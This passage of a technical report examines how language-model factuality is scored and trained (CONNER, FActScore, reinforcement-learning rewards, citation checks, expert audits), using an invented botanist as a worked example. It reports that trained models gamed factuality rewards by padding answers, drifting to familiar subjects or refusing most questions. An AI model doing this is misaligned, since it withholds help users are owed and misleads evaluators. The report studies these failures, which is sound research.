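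| Relevance | Whether the passage fits the query | A ranking model trained on web search data rates the match |
| Coherence | Whether the passage reads well | Language models rate each sentence and the links between sentences |
| Informativeness | Whether the passage adds anything unexpected | A small language model estimates how surprising the text is |
| Helpfulness | Whether the passage makes the right answer more likely | The passage competes with randomly chosen ones |
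| Validity | Whether the final answer is correct | An NLI model compares it with a stored answer or, in dialogue, with evidence |

Informativeness is independent of truth. "Chicago" gets a higher score than "Washington" as the capital of the United States, because it is more surprising.

For factuality, let s_i be the sentences of the passage and e_ij the pieces of evidence that a search returns for sentence i:

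S_fact = min_i max_j NLI(s_i, e_ij)

The NLI model returns probabilities for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. For each sentence, CONNER keeps the evidence with the highest entailment probability. It then selects the sentence for which that probability is lowest and uses its three probabilities as the passage's scores for consistent, unverified and inconsistent content. Users who tolerate more error can use the mean or maximum across sentences instead of the minimum.

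Suppose a model writes two true sentences about Ana Reis, the invented botanist. A Wikipedia search returns her short article, which doesn't mention moss, and a general article about mosses. The entailment probabilities are also invented.

| Sentence | Her article | Article on mosses | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Reis is a Portuguese botanist. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| She has described twelve species of moss. | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

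The passage's factuality score is the lower of the two best-match scores, 0.05. Their mean would be 0.51. If the search also returned the newspaper profile of Reis, the second sentence might score 0.96, and so would the whole passage.

Taking the minimum magnifies differences in coverage, much as the strict score in WildHallucinations does. If a passage has five true sentences and the source covers each one independently with 95% probability, the chance that all five pass is 77%. At 80% coverage, that chance falls to 33%, even if every verdict correctly reflects the source.

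### Agreement with people's ratings

Three annotators rated the factuality of 320 passages for questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. The dense retriever DPR supplied passages from Wikipedia, and the three language models wrote their own. A passage got 2 if evidence confirmed every sentence, 1 if at least one sentence was unverified, and 0 if evidence contradicted any sentence. Chen and colleagues compared these ratings with CONNER's score and with older metrics, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

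| Metric | DPR | FLAN-T5 | LLaMA | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONNER factuality | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Names missing from the reference text | −0.24 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| Three NLI metrics using the reference text | 0.18 to 0.23 | 0.47 to 0.51 | 0.26 to 0.27 | 0.32 to 0.38 |

The older metrics compare a passage with one reference text, the Wikipedia paragraph that the dataset supplies for the question. The names metric counts any person, place or organisation named in the passage as an error if it is missing from that paragraph. If the paragraph about Reis gave only her nationality and profession, a passage that correctly named her museum would lose points. A model that writes freely often includes true facts that are not in the reference.

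CONNER searches for evidence after the model has written the passage, so it can look for support for whatever the passage mentions. In a test on dialogue data, adding the reference text to CONNER's evidence made almost no difference once the search returned more than ten passages.

Chen and colleagues write that the older metrics often fail in "emerging knowledge generation scenarios", where "emerging" describes the new task of having models write the knowledge, not new fields of knowledge. Both of their datasets draw on Wikipedia, so the correlations are no evidence that CONNER would work on a new science.

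The annotators also relied on Wikipedia, searching Google for each sentence and using the top Wikipedia page as evidence. The correlations of 0.63 to 0.66 therefore measure how well CONNER reproduces a person's check against Wikipedia. If a true sentence is missing from Wikipedia, CONNER and the annotators will both give it a low score, and their agreement will look like a success. Wikipedia is much larger than a single reference paragraph, but scoring against either one penalizes true statements that it omits.

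### Wikipedia passages checked against Wikipedia

These are CONNER's results for 500 questions from Natural Questions. The language models saw no example passages first.

| Source of the passage | Consistent | Unverified | Inconsistent | Validity of the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 97.78% | 2.23% | 0.00% | 36.86% |
| LLaMA | 94.20% | 4.80% | 1.00% | 42.00% |
| ChatGPT | 83.63% | 13.6% | 2.77% | 43.35% |
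| FLAN-T5 | 58.40% | 27.80% | 13.80% | 32.47% |

DPR's score is circular because DPR copies its passages from Wikipedia and CONNER then checks them against Wikipedia. The passages would score close to 100% however many mistakes Wikipedia contained. The missing 2% probably comes from errors in the search or the NLI model. The score is useful as a test of the checker, but not as evidence that retrieved passages are more accurate than generated ones.

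ChatGPT scored about 14 points lower than DPR. Contradictions account for less than 3 of those points, and the rest comes from additional unverified content. ChatGPT would be about 97% accurate if all of its unverified content were true, and about 84% accurate if none of it were. The low rate of contradictions doesn't show how much of the unverified content is true, because Wikipedia rarely contradicts an invented detail.

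Prompting the models for Wikipedia knowledge may have narrowed the gap, since it probably kept the passages closer to Wikipedia's content than an open request would have.

A higher factuality score also didn't guarantee better answers. ChatGPT's passages led to the most valid answers, and DPR's did worse than LLaMA's. Chen and colleagues attribute DPR's result mainly to irrelevant passages. For a question about acidic rain, sleet or snow, DPR retrieved an accurate passage about ice pellets, and the final answer was "icy rain".

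They acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on Wikipedia and hope to widen it. They chose Wikipedia partly for its quality and partly because all the models had trained on it, which made the comparison fairer. That is a good reason to use Wikipedia when comparing these models on familiar knowledge, but the evaluation leaves out knowledge that Wikipedia lacks.

They also found that LLaMA's factuality score was lower for topics whose Wikipedia pages had fewer views between 2015 and 2021. They concluded that the model is less reliable on rare knowledge, but having less evidence on rarely viewed topics could also explain part of the drop.

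### Ranking, picking and filtering

When a system acts on the scores, missing evidence also affects what the system does. Suppose a scorer checks each claim in three drafts about Reis against her Wikipedia article, which says only that she is a Portuguese botanist born in 1962.

| Draft | True claims | Claims in Wikipedia | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Ana Reis, born in 1962, is a Portuguese botanist." | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% |
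| B: "Ana Reis is a Portuguese botanist. She has described twelve species of moss and runs the herbarium at the city museum." | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| C: "Ana Reis, born in 1961, is a Portuguese botanist." | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 67% |

If one model usually writes drafts like B and another writes drafts like C, a ranking will put the second model first, although only its drafts contain a mistake.

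A system that picks the highest-scoring draft will choose A and lose the moss and the herbarium. Generating more drafts makes this more likely. If 20% of a model's drafts are like A, the system will pick one of them 67% of the time when choosing from five drafts and 89% of the time when choosing from ten.

If a developer keeps only texts scoring at least 60% as training data, A and C will remain. The data will then include the wrong birth year but leave out the moss. Filtering also changes the mix of topics. Suppose half of a collection is about well-documented topics, with 95% coverage, and half is about under-documented ones, with 50% coverage. Every text makes five independent claims, all true, and a filter requires support for at least four. It will keep 98% of the first group and 19% of the second, so under-documented topics will shrink from half of the collection to 16%.

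Chen and colleagues had ChatGPT write five passages for each query, then used CONNER to select the one with the best weighted combination of factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. Helpfulness rose 43%, from 0.146 to 0.209. Validity rose only from 43.45% to 44.28%, or about 4 questions in 500, which could easily be chance.

They also used CONNER to choose eight example passages for ChatGPT's prompt from a pool of 30. The factuality of the passages ChatGPT generated rose from 85.8% to 87.7%. Relevance and coherence also rose, while informativeness fell from 0.792 to 0.775. A shift toward familiar content would lower informativeness, but the drop is small, and the informativeness measure doesn't distinguish surprising truths from surprising mistakes.

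### Training models on factuality scores

A developer can also use the scores to train the model. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) did this with FActScore. A model wrote ten biographies of each person, and the scorer checked them against the person's Wikipedia article. The researchers then paired the biographies and used direct preference optimization to make the model more likely to produce the higher-scoring one in each pair. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, correct claims per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1, while incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0.

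Tian and colleagues trained and tested only on people and medical conditions with Wikipedia pages, because the scorer needed those pages. They warn that the method may not suit niche domains where good reference texts are hard to find. Human checkers confirmed a large gain for an earlier Llama model, but they too worked from a Wikipedia article chosen for them.

A second version used no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, asked a model that question 20 times, and rewarded claims whose answers mostly agreed. The number of incorrect claims fell almost as far, to 2.1 per biography, but the number of correct ones also fell, to 11.3. This method avoids using Wikipedia as evidence, but a model probably answers most consistently about subjects its training data covered well.

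*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) applies the same kind of training to summarisers, with preferences based on several consistency metrics. Summaries are scored against a given source document, so Wikipedia's coverage doesn't affect the score.

Later work moved to online reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers during training and shifts toward those with above-average rewards. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore with Google Search as the knowledge source. For an answer with T claims, of which F are supported, their reward is:

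R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μw

Here w is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality count. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over six test sets:

| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the original model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
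| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and quality | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Training with the reward that gave the best precision and the most detail produced the least preferred answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that the model had added true general statements that had little to do with the question. When they asked it who Leon Wildes was in an early experiment, the model called him an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then listed correct statements about immigration law.

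The first term rewards padding, as FActScore does. If two of an answer's five claims about an obscure person are supported, adding twenty well-documented facts about the person's profession raises the term from 2/6 = 0.33 to 22/26 = 0.85. The quality term was worth at most 0.1 in these experiments, so it can't cancel such a gain by itself.

### Rewards that allow for missing evidence

Another way to train a model is to penalise only contradictions. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a checker found no conflict with the retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. This rule doesn't penalise a claim that the pages don't mention, whether it is true or invented.

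Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on real user prompts but discarded any prompt for which a Google search gave fewer than three usable documents. The number of claims per biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA's short questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time when it had the option. When it had to answer, its accuracy was about the same as before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

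When Chen, Asai and colleagues rewarded a model for the share of its claims that weren't contradicted, it again drifted toward correct but less relevant statements. Judging the answer as a whole worked better, but only if they also kept the model close to its original behaviour. When they constrained it less, it learned to write very short answers.

*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss of content directly. Two language models each wrote a checklist of important points for every question, and a third merged the lists. When Qwen3-4B was rewarded only for answers without unsupported sentences, the share of such answers rose from 21% to 41%, but its checklist score fell from 0.46 to 0.33 and its answers shrank from 16.0 claims to 11.7.

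When the reward also covered checklist points and overall quality, the checklist score rose to 0.50 and the length to 24.9 claims, but only 27% of answers had no unsupported sentences. The checklists counter the incentive to leave things out, but for an obscure subject they can include only what their authors know or what is in any documents supplied with the question.

Some methods avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward that combines a factual checklist with a model that estimates truthfulness, both tied to verified knowledge that the original model could already express.

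In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed poorly supported content before training. They used VeriScore to rate each step of a model's reasoning by the share of its claims that a web search supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to drop or soften content from low-rated steps, and the model learned from the ratings and the rewritten answers. The rewriting raised the average score in a sample of 1,000 answers from 67.8% to 79.8%.

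This resembles the hypothetical filter that dropped draft B. A reasoning step containing only true but undocumented facts would get a low rating, and the model would learn to treat such facts as unreliable. We can't tell from the higher score how often that happened, because VeriScore also supplied the ratings.

The full method raised Qwen3-8B's average VeriScore F1, which counts both precision and the number of supported claims, from 65.6 to 70.6. Luo and colleagues also retested the VeriScore reward and the contradiction-based reward. These barely changed Qwen3-8B's score (65.2 and 65.8), but each raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than 6 points.

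### When refusing pays

Rewards can also make refusal the best choice. KnowRL, one of the five training methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of a correct answer, attempting the question earns an average of:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

When p is below 2/3, this is less than the 1 point for refusing. Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 short questions. It refused 93.0% of them and answered two correctly, while the original model refused 10.2% and answered nine correctly. KnowRL's reported accuracy was still higher, at 5.7% compared with 2.0%, because the metric leaves out refusals.

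KnowRL grades these answers against stored ones. If a reward with the same values depended instead on finding evidence, p would be the chance that the checker accepted the answer. A model that was right 90% of the time about a topic with 50% coverage would have only about 45% of its answers accepted, so it would get more reward by refusing.

After training, models also refuse more of the questions that call for long answers. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of FActScore's questions and the trained MiMo refused about 20%.

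### Is there a pull toward well-documented content?

Missing evidence could push models toward well-documented content, but most published results don't measure whether this happens. The table shows how training changed the average number of claims per answer. The tests differ, so the numbers are comparable only within each row.

| Work and test | Knowledge source in training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
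|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, biographies | Wikipedia | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, six test sets | Google Search | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 |
| Chen, Asai and colleagues, biographies | Web pages found with Google | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 |
| Amatya and colleagues, repeat of the second method, biographies | Web search | 12.0 → 10.1 | 15.6 → 15.3 |

The last column includes both false claims and true ones for which the checker found no evidence. In the third row, each biography lost an average of 16 unsupported claims. If 10% of them were true, the rate Min and colleagues found among unsupported claims about rarer people, each biography lost one or two true claims. This loss wouldn't change the supported count, so a stable count doesn't rule it out.

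Individual answers do drift from obscure subjects to familiar ones. Amatya and colleagues retrained a model with the reward from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, at first without the quality term. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information and then described garden designers in general. The precision part of the reward scored this answer 0.93 out of 1. An answer about a humorist called Shaolin turned into one about the Shaolin Temple and scored 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, the model moved on to the famous soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67.

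These examples show that the reward favours changing the subject, but not that training made the model do it more often. The original model's biographies contained an average of 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims, compared with 1.1 for the model trained with the full reward. The retraining was about a tenth as long as the original, so it may have been too short to show the effect.

This retrained model, FactGRPO, gained precision when its claims were checked against Wikipedia but not when checked against the web. A shift toward facts that Wikipedia covers would produce this pattern, and this is the closest thing to a measurement of such a shift. But noise in the Wikipedia search could also produce it, and the result comes from a single training run of one 8-billion-parameter model. A direct test would count how many true claims the model makes that are missing from Wikipedia, before and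 after training.

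## Designing an evaluation for a new or thinly documented field

In a new field, Wikipedia may lack most of the true claims a model could make, and the web may lack many of them too. An evaluator can't fill all those gaps but can measure how far they lower the scores:

1. Draw topics from the field's own lists or from questions people have asked, instead of from Wikipedia.
2. Collect evidence from the field's own sources and record the date of each document.
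3. Run the pipeline on claims whose truth experts already know.
4. Score the model's texts. Report supported, refuted and unverifiable claims, as well as refusals, separately for well-documented and under-documented topics.
5. Have experts check a sample of the claims.

### Choosing topics

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model writes about people who study mosses. Wikipedia omits most of them, but the membership list of a botanical society or the author index of a specialist journal would include many more. A random draw from such a list gives obscure people the same chance of selection as famous ones. These lists also have gaps, such as amateurs who never joined the society, so it helps to combine several.

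User questions show what people want to know, though they probably lean toward popular subjects. WildHallucinations took names from such questions and dropped those without a usable web page. An evaluator studying coverage should keep those names, because missing evidence affects them most.

The evaluator also needs to sort the topics by how well documented they are before seeing any scores. Wikipedia page views are a poor measure for topics that mostly have no page. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) used citation counts instead, drawing half of its research questions from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000. If the topics are people, the evaluator could count how many documents in the evidence collection mention them.

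Benchmarks that test models on invented topics can't replace tests on obscure real ones. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models about little-known artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined questions about the invented items more often and had more trouble with the real ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, so a guess has some chance of being right. A model could therefore decline to describe a nonexistent botanist and still make up details about Ana Reis, the botanist in this report's invented example.

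### Collecting and dating the evidence

For Reis, the collection might contain herbarium catalogues, botanical journals and staff pages. It should hold full documents, because in a thinly documented field the only evidence for a claim may be in a footnote. SAFE reads only short search-engine snippets, and Fan and colleagues warn that it may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table or footnote.

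Assembling a collection takes work, but the alternatives are unreliable. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots checking facts from memory scored about 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each type of verdict equal weight. More reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search helped more but inconsistently.

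The evaluator should record when each document was published and saved, and when each answer was written. Suppose a model writes in February that Reis runs the museum's herbarium, and she leaves in March. A checker that uses a staff page from April would mark the claim as refuted, although it was true when written. Evidence published later can still confirm an older fact, so the evaluator should match evidence to the period a claim describes instead of discarding everything newer than the answer.

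Dates also help explain a model's mistakes. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. Several repeated misinformation both before and after the charity published its own articles about it. An evaluator needs dates to tell whether a correction was available when a model made an error.

### Testing the pipeline on control claims

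Suppose experts write 100 true and 100 false control claims about each group of topics, without looking at the evidence collection. The pipeline then searches for evidence and judges each claim as it would judge a model's claims.

Let q be the share of true control claims that the pipeline supports and f the share of false ones that it supports, also called the false-pass rate. If a share t of a model's claims is true, its expected score is:

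S = tq + (1 − t)f

Solving for t gives the corrected score:

t = (S − f)/(q − f)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here q combines coverage, search and the fact-checking model, so the evaluator doesn't need to measure each one. These are invented results:

| | Well-documented | Under-documented |
|---|---|---|
| True control claims supported (q) | 92 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
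| False control claims supported (f) | 4 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Observed score (S) | 82% | 46% |
| Corrected score (t) | 89% | 82% |

The calculation is (0.82 − 0.04)/(0.92 − 0.04) = 0.89 for the first group and (0.46 − 0.04)/(0.55 − 0.04) = 0.82 for the second. The gap shrinks from 36 points to about 6.

The second figure is much less certain than the first. With this many control claims, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points for well-documented topics and 16 for under-documented ones, even if the observed scores are exact. Dividing by a small difference between q and f magnifies any error in q. The 6-point gap could therefore be zero, or it could exceed 20 points. Using 400 true control claims for the under-documented group would cut its margin to about 8 points.

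A larger sample won't help if the experts' claims differ from the model's. Experts may write down the main facts of a person's career, which are easy to confirm, while the model adds small details. Suppose the pipeline supports 55% of the experts' true claims but would support 48% of the model's true claims. The correction would estimate that 82% of the model's text is true, when the real figure is about 95%. The same estimate would be too high if the experts chose facts that only specialists know while the model repeated what is on the web. The pipeline might then support 65% of the model's true claims, and the real figure would be 69%.

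False control claims can be too easy to reject. In *Introducing NewsBench*, a test of chatbots' answers about the news, Forum AI found precise-sounding mistakes, such as a market date that was one day off. A false claim that Reis is a professional footballer wouldn't test whether a pipeline catches such errors. If the pipeline passed 15% of the model's false claims instead of 4%, the corrected score for under-documented topics would be 78%.

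To reduce these problems, the evaluator can show the experts some of the model's texts about other topics and ask for claims with a similar mix of dates, jobs, awards and other details. A corrected score above 100% is a clear sign of a mismatch. With the under-documented controls above, for example, an observed score of 60% would be corrected to 110%. The evaluator should also keep the control claims private, since a model might otherwise learn them in training.

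If the pipeline rejects many true control claims, the evidence-swap test described earlier can show whether the search or the fact-checking model is responsible. The search is a likely cause. Min and colleagues examined 30 wrong verdicts by their ChatGPT-based checker. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence either way, and in another 17%, the checker was distracted by other passages.

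An expert audit of the model's own claims avoids the mismatch, so control claims don't replace it. The evaluator can reuse control claims for several models, though, while each audit applies to only one. Auditors can also make mistakes. Of 30 claims by PerplexityAI that Min and colleagues' annotators had labelled unsupported, 3 were annotation errors, typically because the evidence wasn't on the person's own Wikipedia page. Having two experts label some of the claims independently gives an estimate of how often auditors mislabel them.

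### Trials outside the usual topics

Min and colleagues also tried FActScore on scientific papers. They wrote ten prompts, each asking ChatGPT to summarise a paper on language processing, and replaced Wikipedia with the ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field. The automatic score was 73.6%, compared with 66.2% when the researchers labelled the claims themselves. This 7.4-point error is similar to some of the errors for biographies.

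This test is evidence that the pipeline can work with another knowledge source, but the archive presumably contained the papers that ChatGPT was summarising, so it covered nearly everything a correct summary could include. The hardest case is a field whose knowledge is scattered across unpublished notes and conference talks, because it has no such archive. Ten prompts are also too few to show whether the pipeline would usually score scientific texts too high.

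Searching in other languages causes different problems. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots with web search on 2,100 multiple-choice questions over two weeks in February 2026. A model wrote the questions from each day's BBC articles in six languages. Average accuracy was 79% in Hindi and 89 to 91% in the other five.

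Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and a large press, so a lack of written evidence can't explain this gap. When answering in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English sources often gave different details. Across all the languages, retrieval failures caused more than 70% of the errors.

Suzgun and colleagues graded each answer against the article the question was based on, so the grader always had the evidence. A factuality scorer that had to search for the evidence would probably make the same mistakes as the chatbots. For example, one Hindi question asked for the time and place of a Lamborghini crash in Kanpur. If the scorer found only an English report that didn't give the time, it would mark a correct answer as unverifiable.

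The BBC is also unusually easy to find online, so results would probably be worse for smaller outlets and for languages with much less text than Hindi. The multiple-choice format helped the chatbots too. In a one-day comparison, their accuracy was about 16 to 17% lower on average without answer options.

Answers about recent events also change, which makes them harder to evaluate. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (Full Fact, October 2026) describes asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Full Fact's staff annotated repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions covered simple facts as well as topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Staff assessed whether the answers were accurate, up to date and consistent over time, how transparent they were about sources and uncertainty, and how they handled democratically important topics.

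Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods related to the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots sometimes presented old policies or figures as current, and a few answers were clearly inconsistent. Some also described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. For example, whether "Voters need photo ID" is true depends on the election and the place.

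An evaluator who asks each question once can't tell whether a wrong answer is typical. Asking it on several days shows how much the answers vary, but even ten weeks of answers to 22 questions are weak evidence about other topics. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the results in full, so others will be able to check how the charity judged the answers.

### Checking the model's own citations

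An evaluator can require the model to cite a source for each claim, and then check the claim against that source, instead of choosing a fixed knowledge source. This lets a model writing about Reis cite a herbarium catalogue that the evaluator had never heard of.

HalluHard does this with 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each conversation has three turns, with another model writing the follow-up questions. For every subject except programming, the checker works as follows:

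1. A model extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. The program searches the web for the cited source, in up to five rounds, and downloads full pages and PDFs.
3. It selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words in all.
4. A model decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether it fully supports the claim. If the model can't decide, another model with web search takes over.

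The claim counts as a hallucination if the citation fails either test. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed, for two models from late 2025:

| Model | Research questions | Medical guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 75.3 | 74.0 |
| The same, with web search | 52.6 | 48.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0 | 85.6 |
| The same, with web search | 29.6 | 29.2 |

A true claim fails if the model cites the wrong paper, or if the right paper supports only part of it, so the 86% of Claude's medical claims that failed without web search may not all have been false. On research questions, web search reduced the share of claims with a faulty reference to about 7% for both models. In most of the remaining failures, the source was real but didn't fully support the claim.

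This method can also favour well-documented material, the bias it was supposed to avoid. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited many more encyclopedic sources than GPT, which more often cited research papers. They think this probably explains why Claude's claims failed the content test less often on research questions (29.5% compared with 51.6%). Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open directly from the links they found. A model that relies on encyclopedias may therefore score better than one that relies on specialist papers.

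Under the instructions Fan and colleagues give for court cases, the checker accepts a source only if it exists online. A correct citation to a printed book or an unpublished field notebook would fail. If the source is online but the page blocks the checker, the claim doesn't count as a hallucination, so a false claim can go undetected. The checker also ignores claims without citations.

Good sources don't guarantee true answers. In NewsBench, Claude had the best average source quality, but 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the study used more than 3,100 questions.

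Running the checks is fairly cheap. Fan and colleagues paid about $0.11 for searches to check ten answers containing about 120 claims, plus the cost of running a small OpenAI model. The total was roughly a third of the cost of having an OpenAI model do its own web search. On a sample of research claims, the checker agreed with people's judgments of content 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE.

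### Writing questions from specialist sources

Another option is to ask short questions with stored answers, as in the tests described earlier, but to take the answers from specialist publications.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built such a test for Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models. GPT-5 wrote and filtered 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The models answer without web access, and the instructions tell them to admit when they don't know. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, the score is:

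100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

A correct answer adds a point, a wrong one subtracts a point, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. Guessing therefore raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. In the original test, the best model scored only 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 tested.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46, although it gives the most correct answers (68%). The published rates imply that Gemini answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, while Claude answers about 22% incorrectly. A test that counted only correct answers would have ranked Claude above Gemini.

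Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs each of them once. Running the test is simple, and most of the effort goes into finding reliable sources, then reviewing the questions and removing any that are ambiguous or too easy.

The choice of sources also introduces bias. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English and that many sources come from English-speaking countries, including the US and the UK. They also warn that having GPT-5 write the questions might help related models. The test includes only facts that already appear in an authoritative publication, so it leaves out the newest and least documented knowledge.

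### Asking experts

Experts can judge claims that no document covers, but the work is slow. For HalluHard's check on research claims, two postgraduate students needed around 10 hours for just over 120 claims, because they had to understand the papers first. At that pace, an audit of 400 claims would take more than 30 hours. The students also disagreed on 7.5% of the judgments about whether a source supported a claim.

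Experts can also share their field's mistakes, or reject a new result that later proves right. In a very small field, the only person who knows the answer may be the subject of the text. Reis knows whether she taught in Porto, but she isn't an impartial judge of her work's importance.

| Method | Main cost | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|
| Checking citations | Searches and model fees; no need to build a collection | Favours sources that are online and easy for software to read |
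| Specialist questions | Writing and reviewing the questions | Favours facts that established, mostly English-language sources have published |
| Expert judgment | Many hours of skilled work | Favours what the chosen experts already know and accept |

In a new field, expert judgment is hard to avoid for claims that appear in no document. Citation checks can reduce the experts' work by settling claims that have a usable source.

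### When no evidence exists or the sources conflict

Some claims can't be verified from documents, however long the evaluator searches. Suppose a model writes that Reis prefers to collect moss in winter, and nobody has written about this. An expert who has worked with her could confirm it in a dated statement that explains how they know. The evaluator can report such claims as "confirmed by testimony", separately from those that documents support, so that readers can decide how much to trust them.

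An automatic method can help decide which claims to send to experts. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared ways to estimate a model's reliability without using outside evidence. They included a new set of 400 questions on chemistry, physics, biology and geography. In one simple method, the model answers the same prompt several more times, and an NLI model estimates how strongly each new answer supports a claim from the first:

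confidence = (1/m) × Σ_j P(answer j entails the claim)

Here m is the number of new answers. This method worked as well as or better than more complicated ones for judging single claims. But a model that gives the same wrong birth year every time will still get a high confidence score. The evaluator can therefore use low confidence to find likely mistakes, but shouldn't count high confidence as support for a claim. Experts still need a random sample for the audit, because a sample of suspicious claims would make the model look less accurate than it is.

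Evaluators need to set a rule before scoring for which source to trust when sources conflict. For a birth year, an official register could outrank a newspaper profile. Going with the majority of sources is a poor rule, because ten websites may have copied the same mistake.

Experts sometimes disagree. If another botanist argued that two of Reis's twelve mosses belong to the same species, the claim that she discovered twelve species would depend on whose classification the evaluator accepts. The evaluator could still check her papers to see whether she described twelve mosses as new species, but shouldn't silently substitute this narrower claim for the broader one, which may be the only one the model made. The broader claim should be listed as unverifiable, with a note that the sources conflict.

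If most claims are unverifiable and experts can't settle them, the evaluator shouldn't publish a single factuality score or rank models by it. The evaluator can still report a range for the share of true claims, such as 46% to 97% for the under-documented topics in the table below.

The example below reuses the observed scores and control results from above, and the corrected scores from the invented audit. Its other figures are also invented.

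| Answers and evidence from 1–7 November 2026 | Well-documented | Under-documented |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the sample | 100 | 100 |
| Topics the model declined | 3 | 24 |
| Claims supported | 82% | 46% |
| Claims refuted | 5% | 3% |
| Claims unverifiable | 13% | 51% |
| – of which sources conflict | 1% | 6% |
| Share true, corrected with control claims | 89% ± 5 | 82% ± 16 |
| Share true, corrected with an expert audit | 86% ± 3 | 76% ± 6 |

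The audit's estimates are lower, but both pairs agree within their margins. The difference could be due to chance, or the model's false claims may have been more convincing than the experts' control claims. The audit is the better guide here because it uses the model's own claims and has narrower margins.

The figures for under-documented claims cover only the 76 topics that the model did not refuse to write about, which were probably the ones it could describe most accurately.
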